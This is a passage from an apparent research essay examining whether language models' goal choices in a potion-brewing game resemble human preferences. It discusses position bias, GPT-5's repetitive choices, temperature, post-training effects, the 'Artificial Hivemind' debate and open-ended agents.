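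Language models show this sort of bias in many other tasks, which makes it even less plausible as a personal preference. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favour early positions as a list of options gets longer, even when the numbering runs backwards. The bias may partly come from post-training. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a position bias in every reward model it tested, and nearly all preferred the first option to the last. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that examples in the prompt can also add to the bias, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it in almost all models.

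If a few lines of reasoning remove a preference, the model probably did not endorse it. Results from the alchemy game were mixed. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's preference for later potions disappeared on average, but Gemini's favourite moved closer to the top of the list.

People also show position bias, clicking on search results partly because the results are near the top. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models chose among 48 songs, and most spread their choices almost evenly over the list when its order was random. The paper raises the possibility that position influenced people's choices much more than the models' when the songs were listed in order of popularity. So we can't use a bias towards the top of a list to tell whether a choice is human.

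GPT-5's repetition is a harder case. It persisted when the model reasoned first, when it posed as a student, and when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. The repetition also had a recognisable purpose, because GPT-5 repeated a potion it could brew. Many people replay an easy level of a video game because they like winning, and that goal is their own even if it is dull.

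But GPT-5's preference for certain success may come from its developer. Post-training often rewards a model for completing tasks, which could teach it to choose tasks it can complete. The goal would then come from the people who designed the rewards, even though most people choose differently. A researcher could look for signs that GPT-5 endorses its goal by telling it, halfway through, that a test on all six potions was coming. If it started learning the others, it would at least be choosing goals for reasons. If it kept brewing the same potion, we would have more reason to call the repetition a habit.

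### Averages and post-training

A model learns from many people, so it isn't obvious whose choices a faithful copy should resemble. It could behave like a different person in each run, in which case 50 runs should vary about as much as 50 people. It could also behave like a blend of everyone in every run, in which case the runs should be similar to each other and close to the human average. The mathematics ratings look more like a blend. Most of the models in the alchemy game fit neither description, since their runs were similar to each other but far from the human average.

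But a model could behave in this extreme way even if it had learned human tendencies correctly. People chose the same potion as before 54 per cent of the time, so repetition is the most likely choice on a typical trial. A program that always took the most likely option would therefore repeat itself forever, even though no person plays like that. Temperature, a setting outside the model, can produce this behaviour. At a temperature of 1, Centaur repeated its last goal 35 per cent of the time and had an entropy of 1.41. When Molinaro and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the program always took the most probable option, it repeated its last goal 99 per cent of the time and its entropy fell to 0.01.

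This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5, which ran at a temperature of 1. Its probabilities must already have been concentrated on one option. Post-training is a plausible cause, since it narrows the range of topics that models write about. Developers also reward answers that raters find helpful or engaging, which would favor artistic activities over chores like tidying the living room. Lu and colleagues suspect that post-training explains some of GPT-4o's tendency to choose artistic activities, but they didn't compare GPT-4o with a version that had not gone through it.

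The source text may be unrepresentative too. People probably write more about making music than about washing dishes. A model trained only on what people write could therefore misrepresent how they spend an afternoon, and its goals would then differ from people's even though all of its ideas came from them.

In Mishra and colleagues' study, the model that came closest to people's range of opinion was Mistral 7B Instruct, which is small and old, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest away. The models differ in many ways, so this result doesn't establish that heavier post-training caused the gap. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral's distance from the human ratings rose from 12.4 to 19.0, which suggests that much of its variety was random. Its conflicting answers may only be different draws from the same probabilities, whereas two people who disagree about a problem will probably still disagree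 next week.

Mishra and colleagues came closer to the human range by pooling models. The combined ratings from three Mistral models and o3 were 9.07 points from the human ratings, about the distance between two halves of the human group. Each model's ratings were fairly stable, and together they looked more like a population's. Pooling wouldn't work if all models had the same preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models come close to having the same preferences in open-ended writing. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that a group of 50 very similar answers typically came from about eight different models.

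Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it looked. One of the original work's main comparisons was between answers to the same prompt and answers to unrelated prompts, but answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other more. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that prompting reliably makes answers more varied. In the alchemy game, the five models mostly differed from one another while runs of the same model were alike, so how similar models seem depends a good deal on the task.

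### From a six-option menu to an open-ended agent

Molinaro and colleagues argue that if models don't choose like people even in a simple, tightly controlled game, nobody should assume that they will in more complicated situations. That is a good argument against using models as stand-ins for human volunteers, one of the practices that worry them.

The game provides less evidence about whether the goals of open-ended agents are human preferences, because it gives people little reason to prefer one goal to another. A green potion is no more worthwhile than a yellow one. When the researchers replaced all the names with nonsense words, the models' choices hardly changed, so the content of the goals can't have mattered much. The game tests how a model divides its time between goals, not which goals it rates as worth having, where human writing should have the most influence. GPT-4o had more opportunity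 to show its preferences in the living room, although nobody carried out the activities, and an idea that sounds fun may be tedious to do.

The prompts also differ. Voyager's prompt asks for diverse discoveries, while the alchemy prompt only explains the rules and asks which potion the player would like to create. With Voyager's instructions, GPT-5 would presumably have moved on to another potion after its first success. That variety would have come from the prompt, and the alchemy result may be a good indication of what GPT-5 does when nobody asks it for variety.

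The game resembles OMNI more than Voyager, since OMNI's language model also works from a list that someone else wrote. But in OMNI the learner's progress affects what it practises, so a model that tends to choose goals it is sure to achieve, as GPT-5 does, would have less opportunity to do so.

Small menus also limit how far runs of one model can diverge in the way that the agents in *Is this machine playing?* and OpenLife did. Six potions and 144 trials leave little room for an early accident to grow into a lasting interest. A more direct experiment would put people and models into the same open world for weeks, with the same instructions and some record of what they had done. Researchers could then check whether players' later goals depended on their own earlier ones, and whether this was less true of models than of people.
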